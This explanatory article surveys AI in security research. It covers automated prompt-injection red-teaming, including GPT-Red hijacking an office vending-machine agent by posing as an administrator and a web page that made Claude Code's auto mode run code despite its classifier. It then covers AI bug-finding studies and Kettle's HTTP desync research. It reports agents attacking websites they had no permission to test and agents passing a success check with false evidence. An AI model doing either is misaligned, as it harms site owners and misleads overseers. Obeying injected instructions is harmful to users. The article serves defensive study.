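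Being able to query the target accounts for part of the gap. GPT-5.5, the model that OpenAI trained into GPT-Red, roughly matched the human attacks with a single attempt made without querying the target, and did much better when it could query the target first. GPT-Red did better still, so the training also helped. In a separate test with ten data-theft scenarios, GPT-5.5 kept up with GPT-Red on the easy ones but then stopped making progress. Wallace and colleagues caution that GPT-Red is not better than people in every respect, since people may find new scenarios or kinds of attack that it wouldn't consider.

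GPT-Red has also attacked a live system, a vending machine in OpenAI's office with an AI agent in charge of prices and stock. People set three goals: cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and cancel another customer's order. They gave GPT-Red a description of the system and a simulation to practise on. It then achieved all three on the real machine by posing as a trusted administrator, which shows that an attack developed in a simulation can work on a real product. However, no human attacker tried the same task, and people still had to build the simulation and decide what would count as harm.

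OpenAI then trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks. In the copy of the arena, GPT-Red's success rate fell below 4%. Of its direct injections, which arrive in chat messages, 0.05% worked on GPT-5.6 Sol. When OpenAI replayed the contestants' old attacks, the one apparent success was a grading error.

A model trained on an attacker's work should do well against that attacker, so these figures are weaker evidence about attacks from other sources. OpenAI tried to allow for this by keeping the strongest attacks and some whole types of task out of the training. On those, GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of attacks, which is a large improvement on earlier models but well below the 99.95% for direct injections.

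### Zero successes in 720 attempts

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask the user by default before taking most actions. In its automatic mode, a classifier replaces these requests and blocks actions that look dangerous. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, August 7, 2026) describes a test that the company commissioned from Trajectory Labs. The testers ran 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in automatic mode. No attempts succeeded against two other new Claude models either.

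The attacks had been refined over several rounds, but against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7. They were new to all the models in the test, and nobody adapted them to the new models or to automatic mode. Ten runs of the same scenario also give much less information than ten different scenarios. Zero failures in 72 scenarios is consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 4% among scenarios of the same kind.

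Automatic mode could prevent very few attacks in this test, because an average of only 0.09% succeeded against the latest Claude models without it. A browser test reported in The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* is better evidence that it helps. Across 129 scenarios, 3.7% of attacks succeeded against Opus 5 without the extra protection and none succeeded with it.

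Trajectory Labs also tested GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex. The same attacks succeeded 19% of the time when Codex had full access to the computer and 5.8% of the time with OpenAI's automatic review switched on. Both rates are higher than GPT-Red's success rate in the arena, which was under 4%. The comparison is imprecise because the scenarios differed, and Anthropic, an OpenAI competitor, paid for the test. The results still suggest that a model can resist a very strong attacker it has trained against and remain weaker against attacks from other sources.

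Anthropic's announcement also includes a tougher test of the classifier. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted attacks into records of real coding sessions to find where the classifier failed. The classifier missed 12% of these attacks at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it.

Nineteen days after the announcement, *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, by the security researcher Johann Rehberger (writing as wunderwuzzi, 2026), reported an attack he had designed to test whether the zero would hold up. He asked the agent to summarise a web page he had prepared, and it ran his code. He tried three versions five times each. Crosley, in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*, gives the counts as three, three and four successes, hence the reported range of 60% to 80%.

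Three successes in five runs could come from a true success rate anywhere between about 15% and 95%. Even 15% would be bad for a user who opens a page containing the attack. The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code* quotes Rehberger as calling the results "representative for a motivated attack, but not comprehensive". His runs measure how reliably a finished attack works, not how often an attacker's new ideas succeed.

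His result is compatible with Trajectory Labs' 0% success rate. Suppose Trajectory Labs had included his attack as a 73rd scenario and it had worked in seven of ten runs. The overall success rate would have been just under 1%. A reader would probably have concluded that the product was very safe, even though an attacker could take it over most of the time with one web page.

According to The Next Web, Anthropic told Rehberger that the behaviour was working as designed and that automatic mode is a convenience feature with a best-effort classifier. The company had also said in its announcement that the mode does not eliminate risk, and had recommended that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

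The case shows that one person who is free to choose the method can find a failure that a large prepared test has missed. But an automated attacker with access to the same product might also have found it, and Rehberger had ChatGPT write part of his code.

### Why the comparisons disagree

The four comparisons set different kinds of human effort against different kinds of automation:

| Source | Human side | Automated or prepared side | Result |
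|---|---|---|---|
| Mulla and colleagues | Site users working by hand, 8 attempts per session | Site users with scripts, 472.5 attempts per session | Challenges solved: 47.6% by hand, 69.5% with automation |
| Nasr and colleagues | A crowd, counting the best result on each scenario | One search run per scenario, up to 800 queries | Scenarios broken: 100% by the crowd, 69% by the search |
| Wallace and colleagues | Individual attacks from an earlier contest | A trained attacker that could practise on the target | Success on GPT-5.1: 13% for people, 84% for GPT-Red |
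| Anthropic and wunderwuzzi | One researcher with his own scenario | Fixed attacks in 72 scenarios | Successful runs: 10 of 15 for the researcher, 0 of 720 for the fixed attacks |

The scoring rule matters most in the contest that people won. If Nasr and colleagues had counted individual submissions, people would have scored far lower. Against one defended version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, only 0.4% of the contestants' submissions worked. If OpenAI had scored its comparison by the crowd's best result, the human figure would have risen from 13% to at least 35%, and possibly above GPT-Red's 84%.

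The right rule depends on what the reader wants to know. Anyone can attack a public product, and one success may be enough to do harm, so the crowd's best result is closer to the risk the owner faces. A company that hires two testers for a week doesn't get a crowd, so the average tester's result matters more to it.

In Gray Swan's contest, the best contestants did much better than the average one. Dziemian and colleagues looked for groups of nearly identical attacks that worked in several scenarios and found five. Four of these groups each came from a single person. The largest group worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. The few attacks that beat Opus 4.5 also worked unusually well on the other models, succeeding 44% to 81% of the time on each. An automated attacker could easily outperform most of the 464 contestants without finding attacks as useful as these.

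The comparisons also differ in how much the attacker could choose. On Crucible, in AgentDojo and in Gray Swan's arena, the organisers set the goal and where the attack had to be placed. GPT-Red's training penalised it for stepping outside such limits. Setting these limits allows a fair test of who writes better attacks, and the 2026 results suggest that software can now do much of the writing. But an auditor also has to decide which goals matter and which routes into the system to try. Only Rehberger chose his own route, and no automated attacker competed with him.

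The search that lost to the crowd in 2025 used Gemini 2.5 Pro to write its attacks, while GPT-Red was built from a much newer model and trained extensively to attack. So the crowd's advantage on fixed scenarios may have shrunk or disappeared since then. Testing this would require giving GPT-Red and a group of experts the same live target, information and budget, which none of the four comparisons did.

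AI developers continue to pay people to attack their models. According to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on a model from the AI company Reflection, Gray Swan ran the arena again five times between early 2026 and August. Reflection and other developers are also sponsoring a three-week contest in which people attack agents in the harnesses that companies use in their products. This setting is much closer to Rehberger's than to the arena's.

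## Telling a model what to look for

People can leave the searching to a model and still steer it. When a model audits ordinary software, they can:

- choose a target, such as one website or one component of a program
- name a class of weakness, such as missing permission checks
- state a property that must hold, for instance that no customer can see another customer's orders
- divide the audit into small tasks with separate instructions
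- write a procedure for searching and for collecting evidence

Anyone can pick a class of weakness from a published list, but stating a useful property requires knowing what the product is supposed to do.

Even a well-chosen question can change what a model finds. In Vagabond Research's *The Bug That Shipped*, one author had five models write code for ten common situations and then review that code. The test covered reliability failures, not security. The models caught the critical failure in 13% of ordinary reviews and in 100% of reviews where the author asked what could break in production. For example, one program retried failed requests after fixed waits, so after an outage all its users' machines would retry at the same moments and overload the server again. The models identified this problem once the author asked what would happen if 1,000 clients used the program at once, though a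 person who thinks of that question has already done much of the review.

### Anthropic's test with 21 known bugs

Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2 December 2026) provides the best measurement of how much stating a property helps. A *logic bug* is a flaw that makes software break a rule about how it should work. Programmers call such a rule an *invariant*, and often nobody has written it down. A logic bug may make a program do the wrong thing without crashing, so fuzzers usually miss these bugs.

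AI tools now report many flaws that don't cause crashes. The security company Palo Alto Networks ran an AI system called NOVA on 3,915 open-source projects and counted 14,090 vulnerabilities. Only 8% were in categories that suit fuzzers, according to Help Net Security's *Code review used to be the only way to catch these bugs* (2026). Palo Alto Networks has not named the affected projects, so outsiders can't check the figure.

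Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* describes Anthropic's test. The researchers collected 21 logic bugs that developers had disclosed between 2016 and 2026. Nine came from the database program SQLite, eight from the image library image-png, and four from the compression programs zstd and Brotli. They gave the model the source code from before each fix. In *blind* trials the model had to work out which invariant the code broke, and in *informed* trials the researchers told it.

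To get credit for a bug, the model had to submit an input on which the old and fixed versions gave different results. This grading needs no human or AI judge, but it does not check the model's explanation. The researchers assumed that a successful input came from correct reasoning about the invariant. But the model could submit up to 1,000 inputs per run, so it may occasionally have hit a bug by luck. It learned its score only after the run, so it could not use the grader to guide its search.

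The researchers compared four methods. In *agentic code review*, the model reads the code and tests suspected bugs. In an *informal correctness proof*, it tries to show step by step that the code does what it should, and a step that fails may reveal a bug. The other two methods pair the model with an older tool, either a fuzzer or a *symbolic execution* engine, which treats the input as an unknown, as in algebra, and works out which values would lead to a particular result.

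Claude Mythos 5 tried each method three times on each bug, and a bug counted as found if any of the three runs succeeded:

| Method | Bugs found blind | Bugs found when told the invariant |
|---|---|---|
| Agentic code review | 11 | 20 |
| Informal correctness proofs | 8 | 21 |
| Symbolic execution | 0 | 13, of which the engine confirmed 2 |
| Fuzzing | 0 | 1 |

Mythos 5 could evidently follow the code well enough to find all 21 bugs. In the blind trials, it mostly failed to identify the right rule to test. Anthropic's researchers also conclude that forming a hypothesis from the source code alone is still difficult. The two older tools added little, even with the invariant. In the symbolic execution trial, the model found the 13 bugs by reading the code, not through the engine.

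A blind run that missed the benchmark bug could still find others. Across all the runs, the models reported 316 other bugs in the old code, which an AI judge checked. Maintainers had already fixed or known about 189 of them, and Anthropic was reporting the other 127. Telling the model the invariant helped it find bugs it would otherwise have missed, but also kept it from spending time on different ones.

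The test covers a narrow range of software. Of the 21 bugs, 17 came from SQLite and image-png, and all four programs turn an input into an output that is easy to compare. A permission flaw in an online shop may involve two users and a long series of requests, so the results might not apply to flaws like that.

### Finding bugs and remembering them

Anthropic also ran blind code review with nine models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one bug, Claude Opus 4.5 found five and Claude Mythos 5.2 found 15. Some of that improvement could come from memorization, since the developers had published many of the bugs before the newer models' training ended.

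To check for this, the researchers asked each model about the bugs without showing it the code. Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 recalled none. Claude Sonnet 5 claimed to recall three, but it also claimed to remember invented bugs about as often. Claude Opus 5 and later models recalled eight to ten of the ten bugs disclosed by the end of 2024, and at most one of the 11 disclosed afterwards. No model recognised nine of the 21. The blind results divide as follows:

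| Model | Found among the 12 bugs that some model recalled | Found among the 9 that none recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 | 1 |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 10 | 5 |

Opus 4.5 also did better on the 12 bugs, although it recalled none of them, so those bugs were probably easier. Memory may still have helped Mythos 5.2, so its five out of nine is a safer estimate of how it would do on unfamiliar code than its 15 out of 21. But nine bugs is a very small sample, and a model might recognise a bug when it sees the code even if it can't recall the bug when asked.

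Memory could also have raised scores more in the blind trials than in the informed ones, because the informed scores were already close to the maximum. The invariant may therefore help more on new code than the rise from 11 to 20 suggests.

### An auditor does not know which property is broken

In the informed trials, Anthropic's researchers worked backwards from a bug that someone had already found and fixed. An auditor without such a bug could write down hundreds of properties that a database should have, and the code would satisfy nearly all of them. Telling the model which property the code violates shows it where to look as well as defining correct behaviour. The informed scores are therefore closer to an upper limit on what an auditor's guidance could achieve than to an estimate of it.

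An auditor could instead write a list of 200 properties and have the model test each one. Anthropic's results suggest the model would probably find the bug if the right property were on the list. But the cost would grow with the list, and the informed trials included only properties that the code broke, so they don't show how many false alarms the other 199 would produce.

The most important property of some software is publicly known. The programming language Rust, for example, is designed so that "safe" code cannot use memory the program has already released. In a separate search for unknown bugs, Anthropic's researchers found that the Rust compiler could accept safe code that did this. They also found more than 100 bugs in the part of Linux that checks whether small programs can safely run in the core of the operating system. An auditor of either system could have named the property to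 test without knowing that a bug existed.

In other cases, only the developers know which properties matter. Category Labs, which develops blockchain software, proved that any transaction the network accepts will still be able to pay its fee when the software executes it. If a transaction could not pay, the software would stop processing the whole block. The proof took four person-weeks of manual work in July 2025, and the company now thinks AI agents could do more than 95% of it. An outsider's agent could help with the proof but might not identify this as the property to prove.

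A model can also guess the properties itself. *Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing*, by Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues, describes an agent that reads a program's code and documentation, proposes properties and has a testing tool search for inputs that break them. The agent looks for bugs in general, not only security weaknesses. One function in the numerical library NumPy draws random numbers from a distribution of positive values, so the agent proposed that its results should never be negative. Some were negative, and the maintainers accepted a fix.

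The agent also tested a function that calculates the date of Easter and found that it sometimes returned a date that wasn't a Sunday. The maintainers replied that this was intended because the function can use an older calendar. The researchers concluded that when code depends on an unstated assumption, only its maintainers can decide which property is correct. They also reviewed 50 of the agent's 984 reports by hand and found that 56% of those described valid bugs.

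Code-Augur, a system described in *The Jagged Neurosymbolic Frontier*, guesses how a program is meant to behave, adds those guesses to the code as automatic checks, and has a fuzzer try to break them. It found 34% to 370% more bugs than other leading AI agents on two benchmarks. Fuzzing did badly in Anthropic's test, but that test used different bugs and a different fuzzer setup. The checks stay in the code, where a developer who knows the intended behaviour can correct a wrong guess.

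### A narrow target and a broad one

Choosing a target helps the model less than stating the broken property, because it tells the model where to look but not what to look for. *Testing AI Agents on Web Security Challenges*, by the cloud security company Wiz Research and the AI security company Irregular, measured how much choosing a target helps. The companies built ten small websites, each with a weakness based on a real incident, and tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. An agent succeeded if it retrieved a *flag*, a unique piece of text that it was supposed to reach by exploiting the weakness. A professional penetration tester had already solved all ten challenges before the agents were tested.

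When the researchers gave the agents one website at a time, every model solved the same nine. Six cost less than $1 per success. On the other three, the agents succeeded in 30% to 60% of runs, at about $2 a run. Even at 30%, five runs would have about an 83% chance of at least one success, so repeating runs was an affordable substitute for better direction.

The researchers then gave the agents the domain that hosted all the websites and asked them to find weaknesses anywhere on it. The agents no longer solved all nine, and each success cost 2 to 2.5 times as much. They jumped between websites and ran superficial tests, whereas the human tester concentrated on promising signs. The missed weaknesses matter more than the extra cost, because a success still costs less than $10, while a company would not know that the agent had missed anything.

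The flag was itself a form of direction because it let the agents know exactly when they had succeeded. According to Wiz Research and Irregular, agents without a flag reported more false positives and exaggerated minor findings.

A sentence telling the agents to use standard tools or search public repositories might have prevented some failures. One website had a folder of uploaded files that was open to the public. Testers usually look for such folders with a standard tool and a long list of common names, but the agents wrote their own shorter lists and failed whenever the folder's name wasn't on them. On the one website that no agent solved, the password was in the history of a public code repository, but the agents only attacked the website itself.

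Direction can also mislead a model. During a real investigation, Wiz gave an agent three web directories that an earlier search had found and asked it how an attacker had got in. The agent made about 500 tool calls in an hour, nearly all of them complicated attacks on those directories, and found nothing. A human investigator then ran a wider search, found a forgotten administration page that still had its default password, and solved the case in about five minutes.

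The comparison favors the human, because the investigator had watched the agent fail for an hour and used a list of 350,000 names, while the earlier search had used about 60,000. An agent with the longer list might have found the page too. Still, the agent stayed within the three directories even though nobody had told it to.

Models are also sensitive to bad hints when they repair vulnerabilities. Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, in *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 repair six complicated weaknesses with different information. With no suggested fix, 24.7% of the repairs were complete and harmless. With a plausible but wrong suggestion, the share fell to 7.4%, according to HeadTopics' *AI生成の“修正パッチ”、4回に3回は「欠陥あり」*, a Japanese news summary. Accurate practical information helps, however. In another repair study, telling agents how to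 build and test the code raised their success rate on C and C++ bugs by 20 percentage points, as Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem* (2026) reports. An auditor who is unsure of a theory may therefore get better results by giving the model facts about the system and leaving the theory out.

Wiz and Irregular tested models from 2025 and expected newer ones to do better. The more recent *LLM Exploit Generation Guide 2.0* (2026), from the Gen AI Security Project of OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, compares human-guided and autonomous AI attacks on live targets. It concludes that both reduce but do not eliminate the expertise an attacker needs. The autonomous agents often produced noisy, repetitive activity, while human-guided attacks could be quieter. Noise matters little in an audit that everyone knows about, but in a red-team exercise a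 noisy agent is easier to catch than a careful attacker, so the defences may look better than they are.

### Small tasks and fewer instructions

GitHub's security researchers direct their models mainly by dividing up the work. GitHub's *How to scan for vulnerabilities* describes *taskflows*, files that list a series of tasks for a model and pass the results of each task to the next. GitHub found that a model given one long prompt tends to skip steps, and that asking for any weakness anywhere in the code produces many invented ones. Its taskflows divide an audit of ordinary software into three stages:

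1. *Threat modelling*. The model divides the program into components. For each one, it records what the component is for, where it receives input from outsiders and what an ordinary user may do.
2. *Suggestion*. The model lists the types of weakness that each component is likely to have. The instructions forbid it to check them yet, because it tended to start auditing too early.
3. *Audit*. The model starts afresh and checks each suggestion against the code. To report a weakness, it must name the files and lines and describe a realistic attack. The instructions also say that finding nothing is acceptable.

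The threat model lets the later stages distinguish weaknesses from features. If a tool is meant to run its user's scripts, an attacker who can already use it gains nothing by making it run another script. A conventional scanner might still report this as a serious flaw.

In this design, GitHub's researchers wrote the instructions, but the model writes the threat model and chooses the classes of weakness to look for. By the time they published the post, the researchers had checked the results by hand and reported more than 80 vulnerabilities. In Outline, a document-sharing program, the taskflows found on their first run that people with permission to edit a document could give themselves administrator rights over it, because the code checked for permission to edit instead of permission to manage users.

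People still chose which leads to follow. When the taskflows found that ordinary customers of shops running the WooCommerce software could see other buyers' names and addresses, the researchers added more shop programs to their list of targets and found similar flaws in three of them.

The researchers' backgrounds also influenced what the taskflows found. Peter Stöckli, a security researcher at GitHub, used to build products that manage logins and permissions. In Help Net Security's *Too many instructions can hold back AI security audits*, he says that work heavily influenced the first prompts. He also says models are especially good at spotting inconsistencies, such as a permission check that is missing in one place but present in similar ones. The many permission flaws in GitHub's results may therefore reflect the researchers' interests, the models' strengths and the condition of the software,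 and it is impossible to tell from the number of findings how much each contributed.

Stöckli also says that older models needed more instructions for the same task, but that too many can now limit a model's creativity. GitHub's team tests prompts against each other and drops any instruction that doesn't visibly help. The best way to divide the work also differs between models. Stöckli gives no figures, so it isn't clear how much an unnecessary instruction worsens the results. But a company that wrote its audit prompts for an older model has good reason to test whether shorter ones now work better.

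### A procedure that software wrote

GitHub's researchers write and trim their instructions themselves. Wang, Ng and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Self-Evolving Playbooks for Agentic Security Auditing*, automated that work with a system called EvoHunt. It keeps the model and harness fixed and changes only a *playbook*, a written audit procedure that starts out empty. Training repeats four steps:

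1. An agent uses the current playbook to audit programs with known vulnerabilities.
2. A second agent compares the findings with the correct answers, which the auditing agent cannot see.
3. A third agent revises the playbook to address the failures in a general way.
4. The system compares the old and new playbooks on the same programs and keeps the one that scores better.

Wang and colleagues used 813 published vulnerabilities from 2023 to 2025 for training and 371 from early 2026 for testing. All were serious flaws in open-source software that the researchers could reproduce on their own machines. An agent based on GPT-5.4 produced working exploits for 4 of the 371 without a playbook and 23 with one. A playbook developed with the Chinese model GLM-5.1 raised one smaller model's score from 2.4% to 6.5% and another's from 1.1% to 4.6%.

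Help Net Security's *A $1,400 experiment in AI security auditing outperformed OpenAI's Codex Security* reports that the training cost $1,400 and ran for one month on subscription accounts. The headline refers to the GLM-5.1 agent, which found the known vulnerability in 11.3% of the test cases, compared with 9.2% for Codex Security. That is about 42 cases against 34, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The gap in working exploits, 31 against 13, is more convincing. But Codex Security runs on a different model and harness, so the playbook may not explain all of that gap.

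EvoHunt shows that a procedure written by software can be much better than none. It doesn't show that experts are unnecessary, because Wang and colleagues did not test the same agent with an expert's playbook. Wang told Help Net Security that many of the best expert procedures are proprietary. The researchers also trained each playbook only once, so luck may have affected the results, and they used an AI model to score the findings. People still contributed indirectly, because the training replaced expert instructions with 813 vulnerabilities that others had already found.

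The playbook developed with GPT-5.4 limits how many types of bug the agent pursues at once and requires a working exploit for every finding. A sample of the findings made with it contained no false alarms. The GLM-5.1 playbook repeats the instruction to keep looking more than thirty times and accepts weaker evidence, so the agent found more bugs but people had more findings to sort through. Someone still has to choose between the playbooks, and the choice depends on how much time staff have to check findings.

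The playbooks ended up about 1,600 and 2,200 lines long, which seems to contradict Stöckli's warning about too many instructions. But EvoHunt kept a revision only if it improved the score, much as GitHub keeps only instructions that help. The models also differ, and a playbook that helps GPT-5.4 might hold back a newer model.

### Whether better models still need direction

Newer models need less help to find serious weaknesses in ordinary software. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 found severe ones without special tools or specialised prompts. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) described a later model that was much stronger at security work. The researchers gave it the program, its source code and a one-paragraph prompt that essentially asked it to find a vulnerability. Researchers at the security company Netskope say in *When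 Mythos Owns The Loop* that they rewrote their harnesses because the old ones had begun to limit the model.

These reports show that a model can succeed with little direction, but not how much more it would have found with better direction. *Will It Mythos?* (2026), from the blog *I've done some things*, examines part of this question using nine bugs that Anthropic's Mythos had found. It includes only bugs that several models could identify when pointed straight at them, then tests whether models can find them without that help. A model that fails this test can understand the bug but has not found it, as in Anthropic's blind trials.

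Anthropic's researchers say recent models are "capable of identifying logic bugs without human guidance or specialized tooling". Their figures support this but also show that guidance still helps. With code review, Mythos 5 found 11 bugs blind and 20 when told the invariant, a gap of nine. Mythos 5.2 found 15 blind. If it would find at least 20 when told the invariant, the gap has shrunk to five or six. The gap might be larger on unfamiliar code, because Mythos 5.2 missed four of the nine bugs that no model remembered.

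Better models will probably narrow this gap further where the code, its documentation or a public standard makes the intended behaviour clear. GitHub's taskflows already use a model to work out much of what a human auditor would once have written down. But if nobody has recorded a rule, such as which suppliers an invoice assistant may email, even a better model will need the people responsible for the product to supply the rule or check its guess.

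Commercial tools are requiring less input from their users. According to iTnews' *AWS unveils new software bug finder*, Amazon's Project C2 has found around 800 bugs in 22 open-source projects. A developer gives it a link to the code and a sentence or two about the kind of bug they want to find.

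## Inventing new attack methods: the HTTP Terminator experiment

In most of those tests, the models looked for kinds of weakness that people already understood. Kettle (2026), in *Can AI do novel security research?*, tried to automate the invention of new attack methods. James Kettle is director of research at PortSwigger, the company that makes the web-testing program Burp Suite. His system, the HTTP Terminator, invents attacks on ordinary web servers and tries them on live websites. He wanted to know whether it could work without him, and to find where a person still adds something by pushing it until it failed.

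Kettle expected people to claim that the system's discoveries weren't original. He chose *HTTP desync attacks* as the subject, which he had researched for four years, so that he could recognise old ideas.

### How a desync attack works

On many large websites, a front-end server receives everyone's requests and forwards them to a back-end server over connections that all visitors share. HTTP/1.1, an old version of the web's protocol, sends requests one after another as text, so each server has to work out where one request ends and the next begins. If the two servers disagree, an attacker can interfere with other people's requests. One version goes like this:

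1. The attacker sends a request with extra text at the end.
2. The front-end server treats all of it as one request and forwards it.
3. The back-end server decides that the request ended earlier, and treats the extra text as the start of the next request.
4. Another visitor's request arrives, and the back-end server joins it to the attacker's text.

The input that causes the disagreement is called a *trigger*. In a serious form of the attack, *response queue poisoning*, the servers send replies to the wrong visitors, so the attacker receives replies meant for other people, often including the credentials that keep them logged in. *HTTP1 Must Die* (Kettle, 2025) explains that disagreements are easy to find because the protocol is lenient and thousands of programs implement it. The remedy is to use a newer version of HTTP between the servers.

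For the 2026 experiment, Kettle counted new triggers, new types of disagreement, and new ways to exploit a disagreement as discoveries. A trigger is more significant if it works on several different servers, because a flaw in only one program may just be a programming mistake. He also required proof on someone else's live website, because a desync depends on two servers, so a model that reads the code of only one can easily produce original attacks that fail in any realistic setup.

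### The rediscovery test

Kettle first needed to learn how to get original ideas out of a model. This is hard to test with a published technique, which may be in the model's training data, so he used one that he had invented but never published. The technique reveals whether a front-end server alters requests before forwarding them.

Almost every server rejects a request if one of its headers, the lines of information at the top, is too long. In Kettle's example, the back-end server's limit was 64,040 bytes, but it dropped to 64,030 when the header contained a certain two-byte sequence. The front-end server must have made that sequence ten bytes longer, so the limit works as a ruler. Kettle tested whether models could come up with this idea:

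| What the model received | Success rate |
|---|---|
| A broad question about detecting altered input | 0% |
| A narrower question that ruled out one common method | 5% |
| A related technique as inspiration | 0% |
| The related technique, given to the newer GPT-5.6 Sol | 30% |

The related technique, which had led Kettle to his own idea, compares a server's response times for a name just within a length limit and one just over it. The models focused on the timing and missed the limit, which was the useful part. In the repair study by Mierczuk and colleagues, wrong suggestions made models do worse, but Kettle's suggestion made them do worse even though it was good. He calls this *context contamination*, meaning that a model sticks to whatever the prompt contains, so every extra sentence may narrow its answers.

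The 30% suggests that newer models are better at using a hint. Kettle doesn't report how GPT-5.6 Sol did without the hint, or how many times he ran each version, so the 5% could be a single success in 20 runs. He also knew the answer when he narrowed the question, as Anthropic's researchers did in their informed trials.

### 30,000 ideas from 138 specifications

For the real search, Kettle asked a model for requests that would expose bugs in how web servers handle connections, and demanded only new techniques. He left out the usual names for desync attacks to make the model less likely to repeat published work. It mostly repeated such work anyway, and many of the results looked like copies of Kettle's own. The best ones were old but obscure enough that a less experienced researcher might have announced them as discoveries.

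Kettle varied the prompt because running the same one 10,000 times would not have produced 10,000 new ideas. Researchers often read technical specifications for inspiration, so he split all 138 specification documents for HTTP and the email protocol SMTP into 15,000 fragments of one to three sentences. Each prompt contained one fragment and an instruction to base one to five attacks on it. After the system removed duplicates, 30,000 ideas remained.

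A fragment this short contains few ideas for the model to keep returning to, and each new fragment gives it a different starting point. A whole specification would probably have led it back to the same few prominent ideas. The rediscovery test supports this explanation, but Kettle did not repeat the search with longer passages, so it isn't clear how much the short fragments helped.

The most productive fragment concerned a label that servers put on certain replies. Kettle says he would never have given it much attention, because desync attacks use requests. The attack the model built from it failed on every website. A simpler version put the label on a request in a standard attack format. It worked on several different servers and exposed more than 200 websites, including an American bank's.

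### Testing the ideas on live websites

Kettle wrote a program to test the ideas around the clock on 30,000 websites whose owners authorise testing through a bug bounty or a disclosure policy. The program sent each domain less than one request per second.

The program first sends an ordinary request that always gets the same reply. It then sends a possible trigger over a separate connection and checks whether the ordinary request starts getting a different reply. A change suggests one request has affected another. This test doesn't require predicting the new reply, so it can detect kinds of desync that Kettle has never seen. Further tests check whether the result fits a known kind of desync.

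Kettle considers this check the most important part of the system. Too many false alarms would bury the real discoveries, and a check for one specific result would miss anything unexpected. The system found roughly 700 vulnerable targets, equal to just over 2% of the number of websites tested.

The program also varies the triggers and combines them. Kettle says it would eventually try over a billion on each website, but at less than one request per second that would take more than 30 years.

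### Dividing the work between AI, code and people

A confirmed desync does not show what an attacker could do with it, so the next stage is to use the flaw to demonstrate real harm. Kettle calls this *weaponization*, and at first he relied on people for it. He gave one of the system's triggers to another researcher, Paolo Arnolfo, who used it to reach an airport's internal staff pages, which contained details of flights, passengers and luggage.

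Kettle then gave AI agents access to Turbo Intruder, the tool he uses for this work himself, and set them to achieve response queue poisoning. Even the strongest models made beginners' mistakes. When a server answered two requests sent over the same connection, which is normal, the agents reported a vulnerability. Changing the instructions did not fix this. The name of the attack also confused them, and they thought they had succeeded when they had only altered a victim's reply. Kettle renamed the attack "Victim Response Theft", which solved that problem. (Some agents also attacked websites they had no permission to test.)

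Kettle concluded that designers should divide the work between AI, code and people, instead of asking whether a system is autonomous or human-led. A designer can start quickly by having a model do almost everything, then move steps into fixed code to make them faster and more accurate. Kettle found it very hard to improve a system whose agents kept writing disposable scripts, whereas a correction to fixed code stays in place.

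Kettle moved the success check into code for this reason. The agents had been adapting a template script for each target, and could change the part that decided whether the attack had worked. He split the script in two and locked the part with the check. The agents still wrote the attack and described what the victim's reply should look like, but the locked code determined whether the attack had worked. They initially got past the check with false evidence, so Kettle added more checks, and he reports that the final version produced no false positives. Each step also started with a fresh context and received only evidence and scripts, so faulty reasoning in one step could not carry over to the next.

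The agents also invented a way to make response queue poisoning more reliable. In this attack, the back-end server sends two replies when the front-end server expects one. The attack often fails because the front-end server may close the connection when it detects the extra data. The only known workaround was to send a huge number of requests very quickly, which can take a website down. Kettle had an agent propose 16 improvements, and agents and code tested each one on every target. The only one that passed delays the second reply until the victim's request arrives. Kettle was surprised that the other 15 failed but moved on before investigating, so the tests may have rejected some good ideas.

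### Following up discoveries with a person in charge

In the last stage, which Kettle calls the *cascade*, each discovery suggests the next. He asks how he could detect similar behaviour elsewhere, and whether its cause makes other attacks possible. He had always done this without thinking about it, and only realised how much it mattered when he saw the system's logs.

Kettle's first cascade began when a bug in his testing program garbled one of the model's ideas. The resulting request made an investing website leak part of its memory, which the program flagged only because the reply happened to change at random. Kettle realised that the system was causing many kinds of dangerous behaviour but checking only for desyncs. He added a detector for replies that mixed text with raw data, which found more memory leaks and a server that sent two different replies to a single request. The double reply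 may be a new class of desync, but the system could not find a website where an attacker could exploit it. While looking for one, Kettle extended the detector again, and it found a previously unknown flaw, now fixed, in the server program Apache Traffic Server.

Another cascade started when the software company BeyondTrust asked Kettle how to reproduce a flaw the system had found in BeyondTrust's products. Working on an answer gave him an idea for a new detector, which flagged a Meta server. Kettle examined the server and found that it mishandled requests whose length was specified in an unusual way. Arnolfo and another collaborator searched for the same behaviour elsewhere and exploited a login server.

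Kettle then found that the HTTP Terminator had missed that server because a bug in his testing program had been breaking every request of this kind. Once he fixed it, the system began testing attacks it had invented months earlier. One worked on most of a bank's public systems. While preparing a demonstration, the HTTP Terminator accidentally stole a long-lived access key belonging to the bank.

Kettle lists this attack pattern among those the system invented and proved autonomously. The idea did come from the system, but the bug might have hidden the attack indefinitely if a person hadn't investigated an odd result and then asked why the system had missed it.

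Kettle's advantage in these cascades also came partly from the system's design. He had written the detectors into the program itself, so adding one required a code change that he oversaw. He suggests that the first cascade might have run without him if he had stored the detectors as data instead and could also keep false alarms under control.

### The automated follow-up and Shared-Parser Confusion

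Kettle next tried to automate the cascade. For each finding, a model received the evidence and the fragment that had inspired the attack. It had to propose one to three explanations, consider whether any had wider security implications, and take the idea to its logical extreme. It made useful small connections but struggled with larger ones that Kettle could see. Telling it that it wasn't thinking big enough helped a little.

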